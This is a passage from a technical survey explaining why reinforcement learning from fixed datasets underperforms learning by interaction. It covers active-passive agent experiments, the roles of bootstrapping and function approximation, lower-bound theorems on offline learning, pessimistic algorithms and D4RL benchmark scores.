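In another version, the researchers froze the replay buffer instead of the policy, so the passive copy trained on the same million transitions for the rest of the run. Its performance still collapsed, but more slowly than with the frozen policy, even though the frozen policy could supply fresh data forever. The difference is that the buffer holds data from many slightly different policies, which disagree about the best action in some states and so try more alternatives. In a third version, nicknamed "Groundhog day", the researchers repeatedly let the active copy learn for a million steps and then reset it. This gave the passive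 copy an endless supply of data from many policies, and it did better than with the frozen policy and about as well as with the frozen buffer.

The variety of actions therefore mattered more than the number of transitions. More random actions after the split also helped the passive copy keep its skill. Since the copies started with identical weights, these results suggest that the loss of skill comes from combining narrow data with a network that generalises beyond that data.

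### Learning values without bootstrapping

The passive copies still learned by Q-learning, whose maximum is biased towards high estimates. Ostrovski and colleagues therefore replaced it with SARSA, which puts the action the recorded agent actually took next into the target:

$$r + \gamma\, Q(s', a')$$

SARSA estimates how good the recorded policy is without trying to improve on it during training. It still bootstraps, so the researchers also trained the network by supervised regression to predict the return that followed each recorded action. The targets in this version are sums of real rewards, so it doesn't bootstrap.

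Play collapsed as badly with either method as it had under Q-learning, even though both should be safe in theory. If an agent knows the exact values of its current policy for every action, always taking the highest-valued action can't make it worse. The network's predictions became accurate for the kind of data it trained on, but its values were wrong for actions that the recorded policy seldom took, and some were too high. When the researchers gave the passive agent a new random network at the split, it learned to predict returns just as well but never played better than chance.

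The regression experiment is the paper's strongest evidence against bootstrapping as the cause. The only maximization left is the agent's choice of the action with the highest predicted value during play, and that is enough to select actions whose predicted values are wrong. A few bad choices can also do disproportionate damage. An agent that makes a fatal mistake in one decision out of a hundred has about a 5% chance of surviving 300 decisions. Non-fatal mistakes are harmful too, because they lead to states where the network has had less training.

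### Optimisers, layers and shared weights

Two experiments do not support the explanation that the passive network lags behind the active one because of a simple training problem, such as too little training. Giving the passive network more updates for each update of the active network made it perform worse, which fits the view that long training on the wrong data does harm. Switching both agents to Adam, a different optimisation method, improved both but left the gap between them about the same.

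In another test, the passive network learned to copy the active network's values for every action in each recorded state, including actions the active agent hadn't taken. This greatly narrowed the gap between the two agents and closed it in some games, so missing information about untaken actions accounts for much of the failure. The gap that remained in other games probably comes from states that the passive agent reaches and the active agent doesn't.

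The results for network size are less clear. On the control task CartPole, the researchers report that wider networks had a smaller gap and deeper ones a larger gap. They suggest that a wide network has less need to lump rare actions together with common ones, while depth may favour overly simple solutions. However, the paper's appendix reverses the trends for width and depth while saying that they mostly match the CartPole result, so one of the two descriptions must be a mistake. Network size appears to matter, which gives some support to function approximation as a cause, but the direction of the effect is too uncertain to support further conclusions.

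Sharing layers gave a clearer result. The passive agent shared the first few of the Atari network's five layers with the active agent and trained only the rest. The more layers it shared, the better it played, and when it trained only the final, linear layer, it matched the active agent. When the two agents started as identical copies, training only the passive agent's final layer also greatly reduced its drop in performance, whereas all the other arrangements did almost equally badly.

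These results support function approximation as the cause, since a linear layer has much less freedom to generalise in strange ways. Ostrovski and colleagues acknowledge that this support is indirect. The borrowed layers came from an agent that had learned by interacting, so the passive agent gained some of the benefits of interaction.

### Mixing in the passive agent's own data

Finally, the researchers let the passive agent play too, and mixed some of its own transitions into its training batches. The gap shrank substantially when these transitions made up 10 to 20% of the training data, and disappeared when they made up half.

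This supports a version of the data explanation in which the agent's own data matters because of the actions it covers. A modest share of self-generated data adds little to the total volume, but it is concentrated on the actions the agent currently overrates.

*The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (Lin, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on 55 Atari games with a tighter control. Two agents shared one buffer and trained on identical batches, but one played 90% of the episodes and the other 10%. The agent that played less did significantly worse. Both agents had the same data and therefore the same coverage, so the difference must come from how much of the data each had produced. This is consistent with the earlier result, because producing 10% of its training data can help an agent a great deal without making it as good as one that produced 90%.

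The same problem affects online learning. Lin and colleagues trained groups of ten agents that took turns to play and pooled their data, a common way to encourage exploration. Members of the group often did much worse than a single agent that had produced all its own data. They still did better than the passive agent in the two-agent test, even though most of their data came from nine other agents instead of one. Lin and colleagues infer that the wider coverage probably helped a lot, and leave a rigorous test for later work. Larger buffers narrowed the gap with the single agent on two simulated-robot tasks, but it persisted on another and in most of the Atari games tested.

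### How much blame bootstrapping deserves

Kumar and colleagues treat bootstrapping as central to the failure, while Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that it plays "an amplifying, rather than causal role". Separating the question of why values explode from the question of why agents play badly resolves part of the disagreement. Bootstrapping explains the exploding values well. Those on HalfCheetah require some process that feeds errors back into the targets, and on Atari the overestimation vanished when the passive agent stopped using its own values. But the regression experiment shows that an agent can play badly without any explosion. Earlier evidence for this appears in the supplement to the 2019 Hopper paper, where stabilising the value estimates didn't stop the policy from straying.

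The Atari result may not carry over fully to HalfCheetah. SAC trains a separate actor to choose actions with high value estimates from a continuous range, so it can exploit errors in those estimates more heavily than an agent choosing among a few joystick actions. The experiments with borrowed targets used Double DQN on Atari, so they don't show how well SAC would have done with perfect targets.

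Double DQN also doesn't represent every offline learner. When Ostrovski and colleagues used QR-DQN as the passive agent, it matched the active agent on Space Invaders and beat it on Breakout, but it did worse than a passive Double DQN on the other two games. They still propose, as a working conjecture, that deep reinforcement learning is unstable on almost any fixed data distribution unless something else constrains it. Their experiments make this plausible for standard algorithms, but they didn't test methods designed specifically for offline use.

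### The same test with a learned simulator

*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) repeated the active-passive test with DreamerV3 on 31 tasks, including simulated walking, robot manipulation and simplified Atari games. DreamerV3 learns a model of how its environment works, called a "world model", and trains its policy entirely on imagined experience. Such an agent might seem less vulnerable because it could use its model to find out what untried actions do. One passive agent saw the active agent's batches in their original order, and another could sample from the complete buffer from the start.

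Both passive agents generally did worse than the active one. In a simple maze, only the active agent learned to reach the goal. The places on its final route had a median of 650 visits in the training data, compared with 54.5 and 37 for the two passive agents, which had wandered into parts of the maze where their models had little training data.

Chen and colleagues then gave the passive agents the active agent's world model. On one hopping task this removed nearly all of the gap for the agent that saw the batches in order, but on a four-legged walking task a large gap remained, so the quality of the model explains only part of the gap. A policy that trains against a fixed world model can exploit the model's errors, just as it can exploit errors in a Q-function, and without new data nothing corrects them.

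The results also match the Atari experiments on the value of self-generated data. The passive agent performed as well as the active agent when about 10% of its data came from its own play. Data from the second half of the active agent's training, which the researchers used as a stand-in for expert data, made the passive agent perform worse because it covered fewer situations. One exception to the overall pattern was the simplified version of Space Invaders, where the passive agent solved the task without help and learned faster than the active agent, probably because it had good episodes to learn from at the start.

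### Good values, poor policies

The Atari agents have no separate policy. They look up the values and take the highest. Many offline methods instead learn a Q-function first and then train a policy network from it, which adds another step that can fail. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, ran 15,488 training runs on eight tasks to find out which step holds these methods back. They varied the amount of data for each step separately, and combined several ways of learning values with three ways of extracting a policy:

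- **AWR** imitates the recorded actions, with more weight on those that the Q-function rates highly.
- **DDPG+BC** shifts the policy towards actions with higher estimated values, with a penalty for moving away from the recorded ones.
- **SfBC** samples several actions from an imitation of the behaviour policy and takes the one with the highest value.

The scores below come from two of the tasks. In the first, a simulated walker learns from varied exploratory data. In the second, a four-legged robot has to cross a large maze and gets a reward only at the end. IQL estimates the value of the best recorded actions, while SARSA estimates the value of the behaviour policy.

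| Task | Value learning | AWR | DDPG+BC | SfBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | IQL | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Walker | SARSA | 94 | 193 | 125 |
| Large maze | IQL | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| Large maze | SARSA | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the walker task, changing how values were learned changed AWR's score by 5 points, while changing how the policy was extracted from the same values nearly doubled it. DDPG+BC roughly matched or beat AWR in 15 of the 16 combinations of task and value method. One reason is that AWR can only copy and blend recorded actions, even when a nearby action has a higher Q-value. Its weights are also exponential, so one action with weight $e^{10}$ counts as much as nearly 3,000 actions with weight $e^2$, and the policy may learn from only a handful of examples.

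The maze is the exception. Its rewards are rare and the route is long, and no extraction method scored above zero with SARSA's values. The choice of value method still matters on such tasks.

Park and colleagues then asked where the finished policies go wrong. They measured the squared difference between the policy's action and an expert's:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d}\big[(\pi(s) - \pi^*(s))^2\big]$$

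Here $\pi^*$ is the expert and $d$ is the set of states used for the comparison. The experiment used three such sets: states from the training data, held-out states from the same source, and states the policy reached when acting on its own. It trained agents offline with IQL on six tasks, then continued training them online while tracking the error on each set.

In many of the tasks, the error on the agent's own states fell as its performance improved, while the other two errors stayed flat. These agents learned very little about familiar states from interaction. It helped them in states that they reached themselves but that were missing from the dataset. This fits the distillation result on Atari, where a gap sometimes remained even after every action in the recorded states was labelled.

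If unfamiliar states are the problem, broader data should help even when the recorded behaviour is worse. The researchers added different amounts of noise to expert policies on two tasks and found that the noisier, more varied datasets generally gave better results. They also tried a change that needs no new data at all. At each step of play, it nudges the policy's action in the direction that raises the frozen Q-function's estimate:

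$$a \leftarrow a + \beta\, \nabla_a Q(s,a)$$

This one-line change improved performance on many tasks, so the Q-function must have contained useful information about unfamiliar states that the policy hadn't learned. This is evidence against the view that value estimates away from the data are worthless.

These experiments use IQL and SARSA, which learn values only from actions in the dataset and so avoid the failure that Kumar and colleagues described. Once that failure is avoided, value learning is often no longer the main obstacle, but it may still have been the problem for SAC or DDPG.

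### Bootstrapping returns in long tasks

A year later, much of the same team found a setting where bootstrapping seems to be the obstacle. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained offline agents on four very hard simulated-robot tasks, with up to a billion transitions each. They tried to rule out other likely causes of failure by collecting broad data and dropping test goals that might need unfamiliar behaviour. None of the four standard methods they tested solved all the tasks. All four failed completely at rearranging eight cubes, and a network with 591 million parameters didn't fix this.

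The researchers suspected that the length of the tasks was the cause, and tested this with a simulated combination lock. The agent must make a long series of two-way choices, and any mistake sends it back to the beginning. Ordinary Q-learning passes information back one step at a time, so a lock with 4,096 steps requires a chain of 4,096 estimates, each of which can add error. A version that adds up 64 real rewards before bootstrapping from an estimate requires a chain of only 64 estimates. Both versions had data with full coverage, but the one-step version's performance fell faster as the lock got longer, and its value estimates were less accurate.

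This limits how far the Atari results generalise. Bootstrapping wasn't necessary for the tandem effect, but it can apparently cause failure by itself when tasks are long enough. It is less clear that bootstrapping explains an advantage for online learning, because online Q-learning also builds its estimates from chains of other estimates, and the combination lock experiment didn't compare online and offline learning.

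Shorter chains improved results on the robot tasks, but *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that learning from fixed-length segments can make a good policy indistinguishable from a bad one, even in a simple deterministic environment with unlimited data. Its results concern what is possible in principle and don't contradict the gains on the robot tasks.

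### Which explanations survive

Wrong generalisation from narrow data is the best-supported cause of failure. It can ruin an agent even without bootstrapping, a maximum in the training targets or any difference in starting weights. It also explains why random actions help, why extra updates hurt, and why an agent that trains only a linear layer almost avoids the failure. The effects of the data and the network are hard to separate because serious harm requires both gaps in the data and a network that generalises badly to them.

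Lack of self-correction also remains as an explanation, and it connects these failures to the difference between online and offline learning. Bootstrapping is best understood as making the failures worse in the Atari experiments, and it may cause failure in long tasks. Insufficient training and an unlucky starting network can't explain the results.

Most of the paired experiments used standard online algorithms without any constraint to keep them close to the data. They show why such an algorithm gets worse when it can't act in the environment, but they don't measure how much of the gap between online and offline learning remains with algorithms designed for fixed datasets.

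## What theory proves about learning without interaction

These experiments tested particular algorithms, so a better algorithm might learn as well from a fixed dataset as from interaction. A lower bound, which is a proof that every possible algorithm needs at least a certain amount of data, can rule this out for a given class of problems. Researchers published several lower bounds for offline learning in 2020 and 2021, along with proofs that it works under stronger assumptions.

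### "What if" questions

Levine and colleagues describe offline learning as answering "what if" questions. To improve on the behaviour policy, a learner has to estimate what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, which the dataset does not directly record. Most machine learning methods assume that new examples will resemble the training examples. Offline learning deliberately breaks this assumption, because a policy has to act differently from the behaviour policy to improve on it.

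During training, the resulting distribution shift affects the choice of actions, as in the Hopper experiments. After deployment it also affects states, because the new policy's actions lead it to states that the behaviour policy seldom visited.

One way to answer a "what if" question doesn't need a Q-function at all. Importance sampling gives each recorded episode a weight, which is larger if the new policy $\pi$ would have been more likely than the behaviour policy $\beta$ to choose the same actions:

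$$w = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\beta(a_t|s_t)}$$

The weighted average of the recorded returns is right on average but can be extremely noisy. Suppose the behaviour policy chooses between two actions by coin toss at every step, while the new policy is deterministic. Each recorded action that matches the new policy's choice doubles the episode's weight, and a single mismatch sets it to zero. After 20 steps, only about one episode in a million has a nonzero weight. Levine and colleagues report that even improved versions of the method are too noisy for many practical problems.

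### How small mistakes add up

Levine and colleagues use a result from a 2011 paper by Ross and colleagues to show how much harm the shift in states can do by itself. The result concerns imitation without rewards. The learner gets the optimal action for every recorded state and learns to copy it. After training, it chooses the wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ in a state drawn from the data. An episode lasts $H$ steps.

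In the worst case, the expected number of mistakes per episode grows as $H^2\epsilon$. The learner can make its first mistake at any of $H$ steps, with a probability of about $\epsilon$ at each. That mistake can take it into states unlike any in the dataset, where $\epsilon$ is no longer its error rate. It may then keep making mistakes until the episode ends, up to $H$ more.

In the online version, the learner acts, an expert labels each state the learner reaches with the correct action, and the learner trains on those labels. The DAgger algorithm works this way. Here $\epsilon$ is the learner's error rate in the states it visits itself, so that rate still applies after a mistake, and the expected number of mistakes is only $H\epsilon$.

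With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $H = 100$, the offline bound is $100^2 \times 0.001 = 10$ mistakes per episode and the online bound is $100 \times 0.001 = 0.1$, ignoring a constant that appears in both. The offline bound is a little loose, because a first mistake at step 60 can lead to mistakes only in the last 40 steps. If every step after the first mistake is also a mistake, the average is about 5 per episode. Doubling the episode length still roughly quadruples the offline figure but only doubles the online one.

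In this example, an expert tells the online learner the correct action in every state it reaches, whereas an ordinary online agent only gets a reward. The example therefore doesn't compare online and offline reinforcement learning. Levine and colleagues call it "somewhat orthogonal" to their subject and use it to warn about distribution shift.

A count of mistakes also doesn't measure how much reward the learner loses. DAgger's advantage in reward depends on whether the learner can recover from its mistakes. A car that drifts towards the edge of its lane can steer back, so it loses little reward. If one wrong action can ruin the whole episode, the standard guarantee for DAgger is also quadratic in $H$.

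### When the quadratic penalty disappears

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, asked whether the gap between $H^2$ and $H$ is real or comes from the way earlier researchers analysed the problem. They study behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which charges the learner $\log(1/p)$ whenever it gave probability $p$ to the action that the expert took. This loss was already common in practice. If the expert is deterministic and the learner is able to represent it, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

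$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The left side is the difference in expected total reward between the expert $\pi^*$ and the learner $\hat\pi$. On the right, $n$ is the number of recorded episodes, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner can choose from, and $R$ is the highest possible total reward. The episode length $H$ doesn't appear explicitly. If each step can give up to one point of reward, then $R = H$ and the right side grows in proportion to $H$ instead of $H^2$.

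The proof compares whole episodes instead of single steps. If the expert and the learner start from the same state and face the same random outcomes, they visit the same states until they first disagree. The probability that they ever disagree is therefore the same along the expert's path as along the learner's, so the expert's data measure it even though the two paths may separate afterwards. The learner loses no reward in an episode without a disagreement, and at most $R$ in an episode with one.

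This is consistent with the $H^2\epsilon$ bound because $\epsilon$ depends on the data. Suppose a policy errs independently at each step. Longer recorded episodes then provide more chances to expose its errors during training, so $n$ episodes reduce $\epsilon$ to roughly $1/(nH)$. Multiplying that by $H^2$ gives $H/n$.

The result assumes that the learner uses the same parameters at every time step, as almost all practical policies do. If it has to learn a separate policy for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ grows with $H$ and the quadratic penalty returns. An online learner can then do better, provided that mistakes are recoverable. The penalty can also return if the learner can't represent the expert, depending on how the mismatch is measured. When the expert acts randomly, some problems require about $H^2$ episodes even with shared parameters, whether imitation is online or offline.

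Foster, Block and Misra also construct a problem with two states and two actions in which every imitation method, online or offline, loses reward in proportion to $H/n$. So no online method can improve on their guarantee in general without further assumptions about the policies.

They still expect interaction to help in practice, for reasons unrelated to episode length. In one of their examples, the expert's first move is random and very hard to imitate, but its second move is simple. An offline learner has to imitate the first move well, while an online learner can get it wrong and learn to correct the result. In another, only an online learner can visit a state that the expert always avoids, and doing so would reveal which policy the expert is following. They admit these examples are somewhat contrived. Even so, the contrast between $H^2$ and $H$ is weaker evidence for online learning than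 it first appears.

### Measuring coverage

A reinforcement learner doesn't have an expert to copy, so its guarantees depend on coverage. Levine and colleagues assume that the dataset covers high-reward behaviour well enough, and call the formal definition of "well enough" an open problem. Theorists did have a standard candidate, the concentrability coefficient, which Rémi Munos introduced in 2003:

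$$C = \max_{\nu,\,s,\,a}\ \frac{\nu(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}$$

Here $\mu(s,a)$ is the share of the dataset with action $a$ in state $s$, and $\nu(s,a)$ is the probability that a policy is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at a particular time step. The maximum is over all possible policies, time steps and state-action pairs.

In an example environment, the agent starts in a room with two doors. It goes left or right, takes one of two actions in the next room, and the episode ends. The behaviour policy goes left 90% of the time and chooses evenly between the two actions in whichever room it enters. Half of the records come from the starting room, so the shares are as follows.

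| State and action | Share of the dataset | Highest probability under any policy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, go left | 45% | 100% | 2.2 |
| Start, go right | 5% | 100% | 20 |
| Left room, each action | 22.5% | 100% | 4.4 |
| Right room, each action | 2.5% | 100% | 40 |

The coefficient is the largest ratio, 40. It would be 6 if the dataset covered the six state-action pairs evenly, and infinite if the behaviour policy never moved right.

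Longer tasks can make a small coefficient impossible. Suppose a deterministic game has 18 joystick commands, and every sequence of ten commands leads to a different situation. There are $18^{10}$, or about 3.6 trillion, such sequences. For each situation, some policy reaches it with certainty, so the coefficient is at least $18^{10}$ for any dataset.

When the coefficient is modest, classical results guarantee that repeated rounds of Q-learning on a fixed dataset will find a near-optimal policy. The amount of data needed depends on the coefficient, the effective length of the task and the variety of Q-functions the learner can represent, but not on the number of states.

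However, these results also require completeness, which means the learner must be able to represent exactly the targets it computes from any Q-function it can represent. Completeness is much stronger than realisability, which only requires that the learner can represent the true optimal Q-function. Adding a single function to those the learner can represent can break completeness, so using a more flexible network doesn't guarantee it. In 2019, Jinglin Chen and Nan Jiang conjectured that concentrability and realisability are not enough on their own.

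### An error that doubles at every level

Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, study a learner that describes each state-action pair by $d$ known features. They assume that every policy's value is exactly a weighted sum of those features, and that the dataset covers all directions in the feature space as evenly as possible. Ordinary linear regression would then work well for one-step episodes. For episodes of $H$ steps, however, they prove that any algorithm may need on the order of $(d/2)^H$ samples to estimate a policy's value. Finding a near-optimal policy can be equally hard.

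Their example has $H$ levels. Each level has $d/2$ ordinary states and one special state, and only the ordinary states are in the dataset. The special state's features combine those of the ordinary states so that its value is $\sqrt{d/2}$ times that of an ordinary state on the same level. One of the two actions in an ordinary state leads to the special state on the next level. The learner has to work backwards from the last level, and its error grows by a factor of $\sqrt{d/2}$ at each level.

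With $d = 8$ and $H = 20$, the error doubles at every level. In the dataset, only the ordinary states on the last level give a reward, which is either $+1$ or $-1$. If the two are equally likely, the special state at the top has value 0. If these rewards average $1/2^{20}$, about one millionth, the top state has value 1. Detecting such a small bias takes on the order of $4^{20}$ samples, or about a trillion. An online agent that starts in the top state can distinguish the two cases after one step, because its first reward is either 0 or 0.5.

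This example's weak point is its coverage condition. The dataset covers the features evenly but omits every special state, so its concentrability coefficient is infinite. The environment has only 100 states, and the problem would be easy if the dataset included the special ones.

### The best possible dataset

Zanette (2020) addresses this objection in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning* by letting a helper choose the dataset. The helper knows every problem the learner might face, but not which one it will face, and must choose all the data in advance. For each state-action pair in the dataset, the learner sees the exact reward and transition probabilities, as if it had infinitely many samples. The optimal Q-function is again a weighted sum of known features.

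In Zanette's example, one safe action gives a reward of 1/2, and the other actions are points in part of a $d$-dimensional ball. These other actions give no reward, except possibly in a small region around a hidden direction. The best action in that region has a total value of 1 in one version of the problem and 0 in the other. A dataset with no action from the region fits both versions equally well, so the learner can't tell whether to take the safe action. The number of places where the region could be grows exponentially with $d$, so a dataset of reasonable size can't cover them all.

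The recorded actions do contain a clue, because their transition probabilities depend on their angle to the hidden direction. An online learner can use $d$ actions to work out the direction and one more to test the region. An offline learner can work out the direction too, but it can't go back for the missing record. With $d = 21$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, Zanette's formula requires at least 13 trillion recorded actions, while the online learner needs 22. (The online learner also sees exact probabilities here. With ordinary samples, it would have to repeat each action many times.)

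Zanette attributes this failure to bootstrapping. Noise can't explain it, because the feedback is exact. The learner can infer from a transition only how the value of one state-action pair relates to the discounted value of the next. If the two pairs have nearly the same features, most of the information cancels out. This supports the evidence from the combination lock that bootstrapping alone can cause failure.

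Zanette also points out that some problems are exponentially hard for online learners, so interaction doesn't guarantee efficient learning.

### When the dataset covers too much

Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) prove Chen and Jiang's conjecture in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*, showing that offline learning can be hard even when the data has good coverage. Zanette's result left this open because no dataset for that problem can have a finite concentrability coefficient. In the 2021 paper's example, the coefficient is at most 16, the agent has two actions, and the learner only has to decide which of two candidate Q-functions is correct.

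The agent's only real decision is its first action. Action 1 has a known value, equivalent to a 3/8 chance of winning. Action 2 leads to one of many "planted" states, which all have the same chance of leading to a win. That chance is 1/4 in one version of the environment and 1/2 in the other, so the learner only needs to know which version it is in.

The difficulty is that the dataset also contains decoy states, which no policy can ever reach. In the first version, half of the intermediate states are planted, and in the second only a quarter are. The share of the records from these states that show a win is therefore the same in both:

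$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{4} = \tfrac{1}{4} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{8}$$

The decoys' outcomes make the other frequencies match too. To tell the versions apart, a learner needs several records involving the same intermediate state, and these are rare when there are many states. The data required grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states. An online learner never encounters a decoy, so it can take action 2 a few dozen times and count its wins.

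Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues call this problem "over-coverage". Unlike the varied data that helped in the Atari experiments, the decoys are states that no policy can reach.

Even with a trillion states, the proof guarantees failure only for datasets of up to about 500 transitions. The dataset also consists of separate transitions rather than complete episodes, which would reveal the answer in this example by showing what follows action 2. The paper leaves open whether complete episodes would help in general.

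A second theorem uses only states that some policy can reach. The number of samples it requires is roughly the smallest of $2^{C/32}$, $2^{1/(1-\gamma)}$ and the cube root of the number of states (with a logarithmic correction). At $C = 64$, the lowest value the theorem allows, $2^{C/32}$ is only 4, so the result is informative only for much larger $C$.

### What pessimism guarantees

Concentrability requires the dataset to cover every policy, including bad ones. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, prove that a pessimistic learner needs much less coverage. Their algorithm subtracts a penalty from each estimated value, and the penalty is larger where the data leave that value more uncertain. Many online algorithms add the same kind of term as a bonus to encourage the agent to try uncertain actions.

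A one-step example shows why the penalty helps. Suppose a hospital has used one treatment 10,000 times with a 60% success rate. It has also tried 100 other treatments once each, and each of these has a true success rate of 30%. About 30 of them will have a perfect record by luck, so a learner that picks the highest average will choose a bad treatment. Jin and colleagues call this "spurious correlation". If the learner first subtracts $1/\sqrt{n}$ from each average, where $n$ is the number of times the hospital used the treatment, the common treatment scores $0.60 - 0.01 = 0.59$ and the others score at most $1 - 1 = 0$, so the learner picks the common treatment.

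The guarantee follows from a short argument. Let $Q(a)$ be the true value of action $a$, let $\hat Q(a)$ be its estimate, and suppose that the two never differ by more than the penalty $b(a)$. The learner picks the action $\hat a$ with the highest $\hat Q - b$. Then, for any other action $a$,

$$Q(\hat a) \ \ge\ \hat Q(\hat a) - b(\hat a) \ \ge\ \hat Q(a) - b(a) \ \ge\ Q(a) - 2b(a)$$

The learner's choice is therefore worse than $a$ by at most twice the penalty on $a$. If the dataset has many records of a good action, it doesn't matter how poorly it covers bad actions. In tasks with many steps, the penalties along the good policy's path add up, and the dataset only needs to cover that path.

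In the two-room example, the concentrability coefficient was 40 because the data rarely covered the right-hand room. If the best policy goes left, the largest ratio on its path is only 4.4, and a pessimistic learner can ignore the poor coverage of the other room. If the best policy goes right, pessimism can't make up for the missing data. Jin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can remove this remaining uncertainty. When rewards and transitions are both linear in known features, their method is as good as any offline algorithm can be, up to factors that depend on the number of features and the length of the task.

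This positive result is compatible with the lower bounds because it relies on a stronger assumption about the environment. Linear transitions ensure that the targets are linear too, so completeness holds, whereas Wang and colleagues and Zanette assume only that the values are linear. The guarantee also needs a penalty that bounds the error. A simple count provides one for the hospital, but finding one for a neural network is much harder.

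Coverage also matters for online learners. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that, given completeness, an online agent can learn efficiently in an environment if a distribution with good coverage exists for it, even if the agent doesn't know that distribution. The two-room environment has such a distribution, so an online agent could learn efficiently there even if the available dataset never shows the right-hand room.

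### What the theorems predict about benchmark scores

A lower bound proves that a class of problems contains at least one very hard case, but Hopper and Breakout may not be hard cases. So we can't use the theorems to predict how many points an offline agent will lose on a particular game. They do show that no algorithm can close the gap between online and offline learning on every problem unless the data or the environment meets further conditions.

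Some of the theorems also don't apply to the usual benchmarks. The over-coverage result depends on random outcomes, but MuJoCo is deterministic, and so are Atari games without sticky actions. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that concentrability and realisability are enough for efficient offline learning in deterministic environments. That result may not apply either, because it requires good coverage of every policy, which may be unattainable in a long deterministic game, as the joystick example showed.

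The theory is more useful for predicting which datasets will suit which algorithms. A learner without pessimism needs data on bad actions as well as good ones, which fits the earlier finding that TD3 often did well on random data and failed on expert data. A pessimistic learner should tend to do the opposite, because expert data cover a good policy closely, while random data may hardly cover it.

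Foster, Block and Misra tested the prediction that when a policy uses the same parameters at every step, the reward lost by imitating an expert doesn't grow with the length of the episode. They trained experts by reinforcement learning, recorded episodes of different lengths, and trained new networks to copy them. They also rescaled the rewards so that longer episodes didn't offer more total reward. On Walker2d, the loss didn't depend on episode length, and on the Atari game Beamrider it fell slightly as episodes got longer.

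On a third task, closing brackets in the correct order, the loss grew with sequence length. Foster, Block and Misra attribute this to the expert, which had to be more complex to handle longer sequences. In all these tests, the learner had the same network architecture as the expert, so it was able to represent the expert's policy. That isn't guaranteed when the demonstrations come from people.

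## The benchmarks and what their scores can show

Researchers have to measure scores because the theorems don't predict them. An offline benchmark consists of a simulator and a dataset previously recorded in it. The learner trains only on the dataset, and the experimenter then scores the finished policy in the simulator using the true reward.

A log from a real system doesn't record what a different policy would have achieved. A 2017 contest on placing online adverts tried to estimate each entry's value from an unusually large log, but the estimates were so noisy that nobody could distinguish the top entries statistically from the baseline, as Fu, Nachum and colleagues point out in *D4RL* (2020). Their own benchmark uses simulators instead, and it became the standard one for offline learning.

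### D4RL's tasks and datasets

Most earlier experiments used data from partly trained agents, and even simple baselines did well on them. Fu and colleagues wanted data more like the records that companies and laboratories have, so they added recordings of people, hand-written controllers, and agents pursuing other goals.

| Domain | Task | Source of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Maze2D | Push a ball to a goal in a maze | A planner travelling between random goals |
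| AntMaze | Walk a four-legged robot through similar mazes | A trained walker following a planner's route |
| Gym-MuJoCo | Run as Hopper, HalfCheetah or Walker2d | Agents at different stages of training |
| Adroit | Hammer a nail, open a door, twirl a pen or move a ball with a robot hand | People, imitators of those people, and trained experts |
| FrankaKitchen | Arrange kitchen objects with a robot arm | People |
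| Flow | Control self-driving cars to keep traffic moving | A model of human driving, or random commands |
| CARLA | Drive from camera images | Hand-written controllers |

The mazes test whether a learner can combine parts of different recordings into a trip that no single recording shows. AntMaze makes this harder by giving a reward only at the goal.

Later papers quote the Gym-MuJoCo datasets most often, and the dataset names describe the behaviour policy. A "random" dataset holds a million steps of an untrained policy. For "medium", Fu and colleagues trained SAC online, stopped it early, and recorded a million steps of the partially trained policy. "Medium-replay" contains everything in that agent's replay buffer when it reached the medium level, which is only about 101,000 transitions for HalfCheetah and 201,000 for Hopper. "Medium-expert" has two million steps, split equally between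 expert and weaker data. Medium-replay is therefore more varied than medium, which comes from a single policy, but on HalfCheetah it is only about a tenth of the size.

### A score out of 100

Returns on different tasks have different scales, so Fu and colleagues convert them to a normalised score:

$$\text{normalised score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{score} - \text{random score}}{\text{expert score} - \text{random score}}$$

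On HalfCheetah, a random policy scores about −280 and the expert scores 12,135. Behaviour cloning on the medium dataset scored 4,196, which gives

$$100 \times \frac{4{,}196 + 280}{12{,}135 + 280} \approx 36.1$$

A policy can score above 100 because the expert score is only a reference point, and it is set differently in each domain. In Maze2D, it is the score of the controller that collected the data. In AntMaze, it is an estimate of the highest possible score. On the Gym-MuJoCo tasks, it is the score of an agent trained online with SAC, so a policy that scores 100 there performs as well as online SAC.

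Fu and colleagues compared several offline methods with SAC, which they ran both online and offline. The last column of the selected results below gives the best score that any offline method reached.

| Dataset | SAC online | SAC offline | Behaviour cloning | Best offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, random | 100 | 30.5 | 2.1 | 35.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 100 | −4.3 | 36.1 | 46.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 100 | −2.4 | 38.4 | 47.7 |
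| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 100 | 1.8 | 35.8 | 64.7 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 100 | −0.1 | 6.4 | 111.0 |
| AntMaze, U-shaped maze | 0 | 0 | 65.0 | 78.9 |
| AntMaze, medium maze | 0 | 0 | 0 | 61.2 |
| Pen twirling, human data | 21.6 | 6.3 | 34.4 | 68.9 |

The HalfCheetah scores appear to strongly support online learning. The same algorithm that scores 100 with the simulator scores about zero without it on three of the four datasets, and methods designed for offline use close only part of the gap. On ten of the twelve Gym-MuJoCo datasets, no offline method reached 100. The exceptions were the medium-expert datasets for Hopper and Walker2d, which contain a million steps from an expert policy.

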